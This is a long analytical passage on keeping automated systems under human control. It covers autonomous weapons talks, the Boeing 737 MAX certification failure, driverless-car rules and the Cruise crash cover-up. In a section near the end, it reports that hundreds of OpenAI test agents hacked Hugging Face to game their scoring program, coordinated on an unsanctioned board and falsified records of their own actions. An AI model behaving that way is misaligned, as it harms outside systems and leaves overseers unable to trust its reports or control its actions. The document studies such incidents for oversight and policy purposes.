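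Greater precision can lead to more strikes. *Testing the Limits* (Opinio Juris, 2026) calls this "mass precision" and argues that it does not necessarily reduce destruction. Suppose a slow process attacks 100 targets and 3% are wrong, while a faster one attacks 1,000 and 1% are wrong. Each strike in the faster campaign is a third as likely to hit a wrong target, but the number of wrong targets rises from 3 to 10. The article adds that the larger volume leaves less opportunity for careful review, which could push the error rate back up.

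This does not refute the case for autonomy. If the slower force would have attacked the other 900 targets later, it would have hit 30 wrong targets in all, 20 more than the faster process. The argument depends on whether better software replaces less accurate strikes or leads commanders to order strikes they would not otherwise have ordered. Comparisons should use total civilian harm, which can't be calculated from accuracy per strike alone.

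Another answer is that hitting a target accurately is different from choosing the right one. If the record for a building is wrong, a more accurate weapon will hit the wrong building more reliably. Arkin's robot could wait for more certainty at the scene, but it would need sensors that can tell a school from a barracks and permission to hold fire when its sensor data conflict with its orders. A lack of fear and anger doesn't prevent misidentification either, since the Patriot has neither and still misidentified the two aircraft.

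### The talks at the United Nations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. At a review conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to the legal news site Jurist.

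Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such an agreement or were open to negotiating one. Most of the participating governments held that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. Despite agreement on the aim, the wording still varies. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, notes that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, while British military policy speaks of "appropriate human oversight" and NATO of "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

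The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia objected on procedural grounds and argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. It had said earlier that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also lists Israel as an opponent.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants binding rules. During the conference it urged states to act at once to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force" (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). In 2021 it had recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and those designed or used to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it said states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of use, and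 the situations in which they are used, and ensure that people can supervise the weapons and deactivate them in time. These rules would prohibit far more than Directive 3000.09, which has a procedure for approving autonomous weapons that attack people.

The parties adopted a two-year mandate for a group of government experts to "elaborate" an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether it binds them only after the drafting is over. The conference president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). Thöni expects the group to work out which weapons existing law forbids and which it allows states to regulate. He and the Swiss government called the outcome a significant step forward. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate,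 and Stop Killer Robots called the result "watered-down".

Even a binding treaty might not cover systems like Maven. UN guidance describes autonomous weapons as ones that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, but a person approves the strikes that Maven helps to plan. To cover such software, the experts would have to widen that definition or write separate rules for how people review recommended targets. The consensus rule will still apply in 2028, so the United States or Russia could again block any text they produce.

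## What can regulators establish before a system is put to use?

Before the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon, officials have to judge whether its operators will be able to control it. Aviation regulators make a similar judgment about pilots. Regulators can test an aircraft in advance, but they also have to predict what its pilots will do when it fails. For the Boeing 737 MAX, that prediction was wrong, and 346 people died in two crashes.

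### One sensor and two crashes

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains how it worked. MCAS was active when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up. If the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the angle still appeared too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

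The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* of 2020, the plane's automated flight-control function, MCAS, relied on only one of them, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it when the plane was flying safely.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots fully countered all but the last few pushes, and all 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor of an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed shortly after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and 157 people died.

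### How the failure came to be rated "major"

Aircraft manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how reliable the equipment has to be. By convention, a major failure may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure may occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing rated an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as major, meaning it might increase the crew's workload or reduce their control. A design that depends on one sensor can meet the requirements for a major failure, but not for a catastrophic one.

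The rating depended on what the pilots would do. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the movement, counter it with the normal controls and, if it continued, follow a memorised procedure for a "runaway stabiliser". That procedure includes switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions and was itself based on the assumption that pilots would act immediately. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* gives the committee's figure of four seconds for the response time in federal guidelines.

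Boeing did test the assumptions with pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the moving stabiliser, not the sensor failure that might cause it. The NTSB found that the crews in the accidents faced a different situation:

| | Boeing's simulator test | The accident flights |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Testers moved the stabiliser as MCAS would | A faulty sensor triggered MCAS |
| What pilots noticed | A turning trim wheel, a heavier control column and a dropping nose | The same kinds of signs, plus a shaking control column that warns of a stall, and alerts that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed |
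| Response | Boeing expected the runaway-stabiliser procedure | Neither crew began the procedure at the first movement |

The Lion Air pilots countered MCAS again and again, but they had not identified the problem. The day before, another crew had survived the same fault on the same aircraft. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit, recognised what was happening and told them to switch off the stabiliser motor. This shows that people could recover from the failure, but an assessment cannot assume that an extra pilot will be present. The earlier crew also did not report having switched off the motor, so the next crew did not know about it.

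### What Boeing had found and what pilots did not know

In one Boeing simulator test, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unintended MCAS activation, and called the result "catastrophic". The first MCAS command on each accident flight lasted nine or ten seconds. If the stabiliser moves at a steady rate for ten seconds, it completes about 40% of its movement in the four seconds the guidelines assume a pilot needs to respond. A pilot who takes ten seconds therefore has much more movement to correct.

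A professional test pilot took far longer than the assumed time, which was a strong reason to run more tests, even though one test does not establish how long airline pilots would take. Business Jet Traveler quotes the committee's view that it was "inexcusable" to withhold the result, although Boeing had no legal duty to share it with the FAA or its customers.

Most pilots did not know that MCAS existed. The alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on about 80% of the MAX fleet, even though Boeing had certified it as a standard feature. After the first crash, the FAA ordered a fuller description of the runaway-stabiliser procedure and told pilots to leave the stabiliser motor off once they had switched it off.

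This was not enough to save the Ethiopian flight. The crew discussed the switches and apparently used them, but MCAS had already pushed the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. Flight data suggest the motor was on again about half a minute before impact. MCAS then moved the stabiliser once more. The Ethiopian pilots had more information than the Lion Air crew, but by the time they used it the aircraft was much harder to fly.

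The FAA also relied on Boeing to review its own work. US law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's employees to do parts of certification on its behalf. This spares the FAA from employing specialists in every system, and the company's engineers know the design best. But they also depend on the company for their jobs, and the House Transportation Committee found "inherent conflicts of interest". The committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". The majority party's staff wrote the report, but the NTSB independently reached the same conclusion about Boeing's assumptions. Delegation cannot be the whole explanation, because the FAA's guidance permitted those assumptions, and an independent reviewer who followed it might have accepted them too.

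### Changes to US certification since the crashes

In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations, including that the FAA have manufacturers re-examine safety assessments that assumed an immediate and correct response from pilots, and consider every alert that could accompany the failure. It also called for reliable methods of checking such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that nobody had a method for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design. The need for clearer cockpit guidance had also been apparent in 2009, when an Air France airliner crashed into the Atlantic after a series of failure messages that did not help its crew work out what was wrong.

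The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and how those systems can fail. It also requires the FAA to approve the individual engineers who act on the agency's behalf inside a company. The Act barred the FAA from certifying new airliner designs after 2022 unless they had a system that ranks alerts by urgency. Congress later exempted the remaining versions of the MAX in return for other safety improvements.

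Boeing redesigned MCAS before the MAX returned to service. The FAA (2022) lists the original system's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser among the safety issues. The new version compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. The FAA also made simulator training compulsory for MAX pilots. The redesign is probably a stronger safeguard than the training, because a crew can now survive a faulty sensor without diagnosing it.

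In July 2026 the FAA allowed Boeing to again certify all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to AP's *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes* (2026). *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the agency had spent eight months reviewing Boeing's production and quality systems. The authority covers airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. An inspector can confirm that a new aircraft has the approved version of the MCAS software without learning how pilots will respond to it.

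### Testing the people along with the machine

Medical-device regulators can check assumptions about people more directly, through human-factors validation. The manufacturer asks representative users to perform critical tasks, those in which a mistake could cause serious harm, with the final version of the device. For an infusion pump, nurses might program a dose while other alarms sound and a colleague interrupts them. The testers do not help, and afterwards they ask about every error and near miss to find out whether the design contributed. FDA guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users and sets no error rate that automatically counts as a pass.

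A comparable test of the MAX would have put ordinary airline pilots through a simulated sensor failure, with all its alerts, without any hint of what was coming. It would probably have shown how hard the fault was to diagnose, given how long Boeing's own test pilot took.

Small tests are good at finding common errors but not rare ones. If a share *p* of users would make an error, the chance that at least one of *n* participants makes it is

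*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

A test with 15 participants has a 79% chance of revealing an error that one user in ten would make, but only a 14% chance if one in a hundred would make it. To raise that 14% to 95%, the manufacturer would need about 300 participants. A hospital with thousands of nurses will eventually see such errors even if none appeared in the test.

### Safety cases and permitted operating conditions

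A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer states a claim, explains why it should be true and supplies the evidence. Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its cars will not block the road when traffic lights fail, because a remote assistant will answer each car within a minute. It offers response times from an ordinary month as evidence. A reviewer can then see that the argument depends on the cars not all requesting help at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. The method is valuable because it makes such assumptions visible, so that someone can challenge them.

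But the developer writes the safety case and chooses the evidence. In its comments to NHTSA on the UN's draft rules for automated driving, Consumer Reports (2026) warned that without meaningful independent evaluation a safety case could become a "documentation exercise". It suggested that NHTSA evaluate the claims itself or require that independent experts do so. Boeing's assessment of MCAS supports this concern, since it also contained a claim, an argument and simulator evidence, and the FAA accepted it.

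Regulators can also limit where and when a system may operate. For driverless cars, engineers call the conditions a system is designed for its *operational design domain*. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists what the UN draft required manufacturers to describe, including the geographic area, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. Such limits reduce what a developer has to prove. If a shuttle may run only at 20 km/h on a fixed route in daylight, its developer does not need evidence about motorways at night.

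Limits on a system's operating conditions work only if someone can tell when the system has left those conditions. A map can keep a car off freeways, but it may not show a construction closure that began an hour ago. Three Waymo cars entered such a closure on a California freeway they had permission to use. The state could withdraw that permission only after it learned of the problem.

### The UN rules for automated driving

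On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. They apply to Level 3 and above, unlike the narrower Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. They require a manufacturer to do the following:

- run an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the product
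- present a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and poses no unreasonable risk
- support it with simulations, track tests and trials on real roads
- monitor the cars in use and report safety problems to the authorities
- equip each car to record safety-relevant data

The rules also cover the people inside the car. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes requirements to manage the transition between automated and manual driving and to safeguard against foreseeable misuse. The rules do not cover Level 2 cars, although these depend most on a person watching the road.

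The forum adopted two versions because countries approve cars in different ways:

| | UN Regulation | Global Technical Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Users include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which recognise each other's approvals | None until a country adopts it in its own law |
| Who reviews the safety case | A government approval authority | An assessor, depending on national law |
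| Status in December 2026 | Not in force | Adopted as a template |

A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the binding version of the rules, which will probably become Regulation 185. It will enter into force in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote.

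The other version may change little in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not write the text into its regulations, though the text may influence what regulators there regard as good evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports a statement by China's delegate that China's national rules would draw on the text and add more detailed provisions.

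The rules contain no numerical threshold for safety. They require, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but don't specify how many crashes per million miles would be acceptable. Without a fixed threshold, the rules can cover very different vehicles, and a developer cannot pass simply by tuning its software to a set of known tests. But the comparison with a "competent and careful" driver is left open to interpretation. In May the United Kingdom proposed guidance that would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the concept, either by modelling a reference driver or by defining good behaviour (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026)). Two cars could then meet the same standard by different measures. The motoring federation FIA called the rules the beginning of a framework and not a definitive validation of the technology (*First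 UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026)).

### What prior assessment cannot establish

Some failures are too rare to measure before a system is put to use. US roads have a little more than one death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is below one per 100 million miles, a developer would need about 300 million miles without a death, since the required distance is roughly three divided by the rate. Even after years of carrying passengers, Waymo had driven fewer driverless miles than that by June 2026. Simulation can add miles, but only in situations that someone has thought to simulate. Boeing did not include the sensor failure in its test, although its simulator could have reproduced it.

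The system may also change after the assessment. MCAS first operated only at higher speeds, and Boeing later extended it to lower ones. In 2016 the company had pilots re-evaluate the hazards in a simulator and left the hazard rating unchanged. That change came before the MAX entered service, but makers of driverless cars send out new software throughout a car's life. Even a small update could change how often a car requests help, and so change the remote staff's workload. Consumer Reports welcomed the UN's requirement for a continuing safety management system alongside the safety case because it should keep safety claims up to date. Regulators still have to decide which updates are large enough to need a new review, as they do in the EU AI Act's conformity assessment.

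Operators also change over time. A test usually lasts a few hours, and its participants know that someone is observing them, but the operator in the Tempe crash had come to know her route and the software well. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused dangerous commands more than three times as often early in a session as late in one, so a validation test that put the danger near the start would have overstated their later vigilance. Testers can reduce this error by running longer sessions and placing the failure late, but they can't reproduce the effect of a year of uneventful work. Approving a design that tolerates an inattentive operator is safer than assuming operators will stay as alert as they were in the test.

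### Cost and delay

Developers object that prior assessment is slow and expensive, and that competitors abroad will not wait. The US government has largely accepted this argument. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, cited long approval times and international competition (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy Calls for Faster Aircraft Certification*). In June the FAA proposed changes to speed up the certification of new airliners and bring its rules closer to Europe's (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA proposes to speed new commercial aircraft certifications*).

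Delay can also lead to deaths if the new system is safer than what it replaces. Suppose six more months of testing would postpone a driverless fleet that prevents 1,000 injuries a year, so that 500 more people are injured. If a hidden flaw would injure 20,000 people before anyone corrected it, the testing is worthwhile only if its chance of revealing the flaw exceeds 2.5%. If the company could detect the flaw after 1,000 injuries, the chance would have to exceed 50%. Testing beforehand is therefore most justified where the first failure does great harm or where nobody would soon recognise its cause. Both were true of the MAX, which kept flying for more than four months after the first crash.

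Regulators can sometimes speed up approval without reducing scrutiny. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* that part of the FAA's proposal would write frequently used approvals into its general standards. This could save manufacturers from arguing for the same approval each time, without removing any test of how pilots respond. Such tests also cost little compared with a wrong assumption. A few weeks in a simulator with airline crews would have cost Boeing far less than the 20-month US grounding of the MAX. For driverless cars, a permit for a few streets lets a company begin service while it collects the evidence it needs for a wider permit.

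## What is needed to judge control afterwards, and is that judgment itself a form of control?

A company that starts with a permit for a few streets will still have accidents that nobody foresaw. Someone then has to find out what happened, whether people could have intervened and whether they tried. This requires records that show who or what was in control, a duty to report the accident, investigators independent of the company, and an authority empowered to suspend or change the system.

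### Records of who was in control

Suppose a robotaxi scrapes a parked van while a remote assistant is advising it. To judge her part in the accident, an investigator needs to know what her screen showed, what she answered, when the car received her answer and what it did next. If the log contains only "request answered", the investigator can learn little about her judgment, just as one can learn little about the nurses' judgment from the infusion pumps' records of dismissed alerts.

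Ordinary cars have event data recorders, which store a few seconds of speed, braking and accelerator use around a crash. These data can show that a car braked, but not whether a person or the software applied the brakes. UN Regulation 157 therefore requires a second recorder for Level 3 lane-keeping systems. It stores the date and time whenever the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or begins to stop the car because the driver has not responded. It also records when the driver overrides the system.

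If such a log contains a takeover request at 14:02:10, the driver's steering at 14:02:16 and a collision at 14:02:17, she was in control for one second. The log cannot show whether she understood what was happening on the road by then. To find that out, investigators need a recording of the driver, such as the cabin video that showed where the operator in Tempe was looking.

Recording also varies between manufacturers. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that cars at Levels 3 to 5 usually store and transmit detailed data, while many Level 2 cars record little about whether the automation was on. Most Level 2 cars are privately owned, so the manufacturer may not hear of a crash unless the owner reports it. A manufacturer whose cars record less can therefore appear to have fewer crashes.

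### The US crash-reporting order

NHTSA has required companies to report crashes of automated cars since 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and applies if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Without this window, a company could leave out crashes in which the software switched off just before impact, as Uber's did in Tempe.

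| Result of the crash | Levels 3 to 5 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A tow-away, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, generally above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

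The deadline runs from the day the company receives notice of the crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, and the company must report even if it has not verified the facts. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can cost the company up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Before the 2025 changes, companies had to report serious crashes within one day and send an update on the tenth day. They now have five days and need to send an update only if they have new information. The longer deadline gives them time to write a more accurate first report, but the regulator may learn of a dangerous fault four days later. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports criticised another change, which ended reports of Level 2 crashes whose only listed result was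 a tow-away.

The public can download the reports, but a company may ask NHTSA to keep the written account of the crash confidential. Companies also do not have to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports alone. In May 2026 NHTSA sought approval to continue collecting the reports. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026) gives the agency's estimate of 9,574 reports a year from about 110 companies. That is about 26 a day, too many for staff to investigate each one, so they depend on the written accounts to decide which crashes need a closer look.

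### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A crash in San Francisco showed what can happen when such an account is incomplete. The car, which had nobody on board, belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultants Exponent.

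| Seconds from the car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead, against the signal |
| −7.9 to −5.3 | She crosses the car's lane; the car accelerates from 9 to 22 km/h because its software predicts that she will be gone in time |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her at 35 km/h |
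| −0.8 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead of it; braking at this moment would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h and then runs over her; the software classifies this as a side impact |
| 1.8 | The car stops with her underneath, and 0.05 seconds later sets off to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants in Arizona connect to the car, which is already moving |
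| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h |

The Nissan's driver fled. Cruise's car was pulling over because its designers had treated the roadside as a safe state. It stopped early only because its wheels were slipping, and might otherwise have dragged the woman up to 30 metres. Its side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without checking. Koopman argues that the car should at least have waited for a remote assistant. The assistants had a connection within five seconds, but the car moved off before they could use it.

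### What Cruise told the regulators

The remote assistants, who were contractors, seem to have known about the dragging immediately. But Cruise first classed the crash as minor, and its crisis team in San Francisco did not establish until 3:45 the next morning that the car had moved with the woman underneath. By the time Cruise met regulators and reporters later that day, more than 100 people at the company knew, including the chief executive.

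City officials saw the full video on 3 October and discussed the dragging with Cruise. In the meeting with NHTSA, Cruise staff described the crash without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play the video, but technical problems kept that part from showing. California's DMV maintained that Cruise had not told it about the dragging either, and that it found out from another agency. Reporters saw a video that ended at the moment of impact.

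That afternoon Cruise sent NHTSA its one-day report. The form asked for details from before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. A paralegal had drafted the report, and Koopman notes that the deputy general counsel and the communications director both approved a draft account that didn't mention the dragging. Cruise omitted it again in its ten-day report on 11 October. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a report under the reporting order on 3 November.

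Cruise had given NHTSA the complete video on 3 October, and NHTSA discovered the omission by watching it. Having the video was not enough, because someone had to watch it to notice the problem.

The DMV saw the full video between 13 and 16 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on the 24th, 22 days after the crash. Cruise had kept its fleet on the road in the meantime because its chief executive considered the crash an extremely rare event. To see what such a delay can cost, suppose a fault seriously injures someone once every 60 days on average across a fleet. The chance of at least one more injury within *t* days is

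*1 − e^(−t/60)*

which is about 2% for one day and 31% for 22 days. California DMV made the same point in its suspension order, which found that the omission had hindered its ability to evaluate the cars' safety in time.

### Penalties and corrections

| Authority | Action |
|---|---|
| California DMV, October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits |
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 fine |
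| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
| US Attorney's Office, November 2024 | $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The utilities commission, which licenses paid rides, fined Cruise the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days that it withheld information, Claims Journal (2024) reported. The three fines total about $2.1 million. Cruise also paid the woman an $8 million settlement, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024).

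The suspension had much larger effects. Cruise stopped driverless operations and recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds after a collision. Eleven employees involved in briefing regulators left, including the chief executive, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. NHTSA also made Cruise report its mileage, software updates and known traffic violations every 90 days, information that the general reporting order does not require.

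The investigators' independence affected what they concluded about the omission. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* reported that Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, on terms set out in the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

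Bryant Walker Smith pointed out for Stanford CIS that the law firm Quinn Emanuel represents both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman adds that neither commissioned report covers safety engineering, and recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. SFist reported that the utilities commission nevertheless relied on the law firm's report and declined the city transport agency's request for an independent investigation. The reports were still valuable because Koopman used their data to find design faults that the law firm had not been asked to look for.

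### The break-in at Hugging Face

Investigators of AI agents may have to work with records that the agents have altered. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' behaviour.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Their recorded reasoning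 shows that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks.

The researchers reconstructed this from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions. METR saw only small trials of such falsification, but could not rule out more extensive changes that it had missed. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping a second record on a system that the agents cannot reach.

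There was also far too much material for three people to read in six days. They left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. They could not find out why a large share of the runs ended at about the same time on 12 July, so their report does not establish whether a person stopped those runs.

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It covered 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned corrections. They therefore learned much about the agents but little about the people meant to supervise them. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR states that any removals important to the conclusions are noted in the text.

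METR took no payment, but companies invite it in voluntarily, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage them from doing so again. METR acknowledges that this influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

Even this limited inquiry corrected the public account. People had believed that only one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI did not give the number in its own report but confirmed METR's figure of roughly 700. It had extended the researchers' access from two days to six and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps.

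METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* also asked for the NTSB's level of access and editorial independence. The NTSB can demand records by law, decide what to investigate and publish its findings without a company's consent. But it can only recommend changes, so even an investigator with its powers would need a regulator to act on the findings.

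### California's lawsuit and the European Commission's plans

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot". If the case goes ahead, the state can seek documents and testimony about the safeguards, which METR had agreed not to assess. The case could settle before the public sees that evidence.

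The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters (December 2026). Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, and since August it has also let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers.

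It is unclear how far these powers reach. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) that some lawyers think an exemption for research covers such tests. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. Restricting market access would not stop a company from running such a model.

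### Control or oversight?

Mark Bovens and Madalina Busuioc, two scholars of public administration, treat accountability after the event as a form of control. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court or a parliament. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *Accountability, Control and Independence* (Busuioc 2009) distinguishes control before, during and after an agency acts, and places accountability in the last of these.

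Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reserve the word "control" for technical and operational measures that people take before or during a system's use to prevent failures. They use "oversight" for reviewing what has already happened and for setting policy for those who run the system. On this account, a stop button is a means of control and an accident investigation is oversight. They draw on a management research definition of control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action", which people no longer have over an action once it has ended.

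Manheim and Homewood are right about the crash on 2 October, because nothing the regulators did later could shorten the distance the car dragged the woman. Bovens and Busuioc have the better argument about Cruise's fleet over the following months, because the DMV compared the cars' behaviour with what it considered safe and took them off the road, and the recall changed their software. This is a feedback loop, like a thermostat's, although its first correction took 22 days.

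The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether control applies to one trip or to a fleet over several years. Manheim and Homewood accept that people can draw such boundaries differently. In their example, an inspector at the end of a factory line may count as part of the production system or as someone overseeing it from outside.

They also insist that oversight can prevent failures only if it leads to some measure of control. Koopman's analysis of the crash did not by itself change any car, whereas the DMV's order took effect at once. Bovens' definition leads to a similar conclusion, since it requires that the actor may face consequences. An assessment therefore helps control a system's later use if someone with the power to change the system acts on it, but not if everyone can ignore its findings.

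Whether later judgment is called control matters when a law or treaty requires human control. If later judgment were enough to meet that requirement, an army could launch Weapon A, which nobody can stop, hold an inquiry after every strike and claim that the weapon was under human control. Manheim and Homewood's terms rule out this claim. Anyone using Busuioc's terms would have to add that control after an attack does not replace control before or during it.

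### Acting in expectation of judgment

The prospect of later assessment can also change how people act before any harm occurs. A test driver who knows that her supervisor reviews the cabin video has a reason to keep her eyes on the road. Uber's operators in Tempe had less reason to do so, because their supervisors seldom reviewed the video.

A company that cares only about money benefits from hiding an accident if the savings exceed the chance of discovery multiplied by the resulting loss. Suppose concealment would save $1 million. If discovery would lead only to fines of $2.1 million, as in Cruise's case, the chance of discovery must be above about 48% to deter the company. If the company would also lose permits worth $100 million, a chance of about 1% is enough. The power to suspend operations can therefore deter concealment far better than modest fines.

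But those who expect to be judged may try to influence the evidence instead of behaving better. Koopman attributes part of Cruise's silence to fear of bad publicity. OpenAI's agents expected the scoring program to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but the expectation led agents to work on falsifying their transcripts. Authorities can encourage companies to be open by treating disclosure favourably, as federal prosecutors did when they took Cruise's later cooperation into account.

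### When the feedback fails

Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure for evaluating supervision:

*coverage × detection × remediation*

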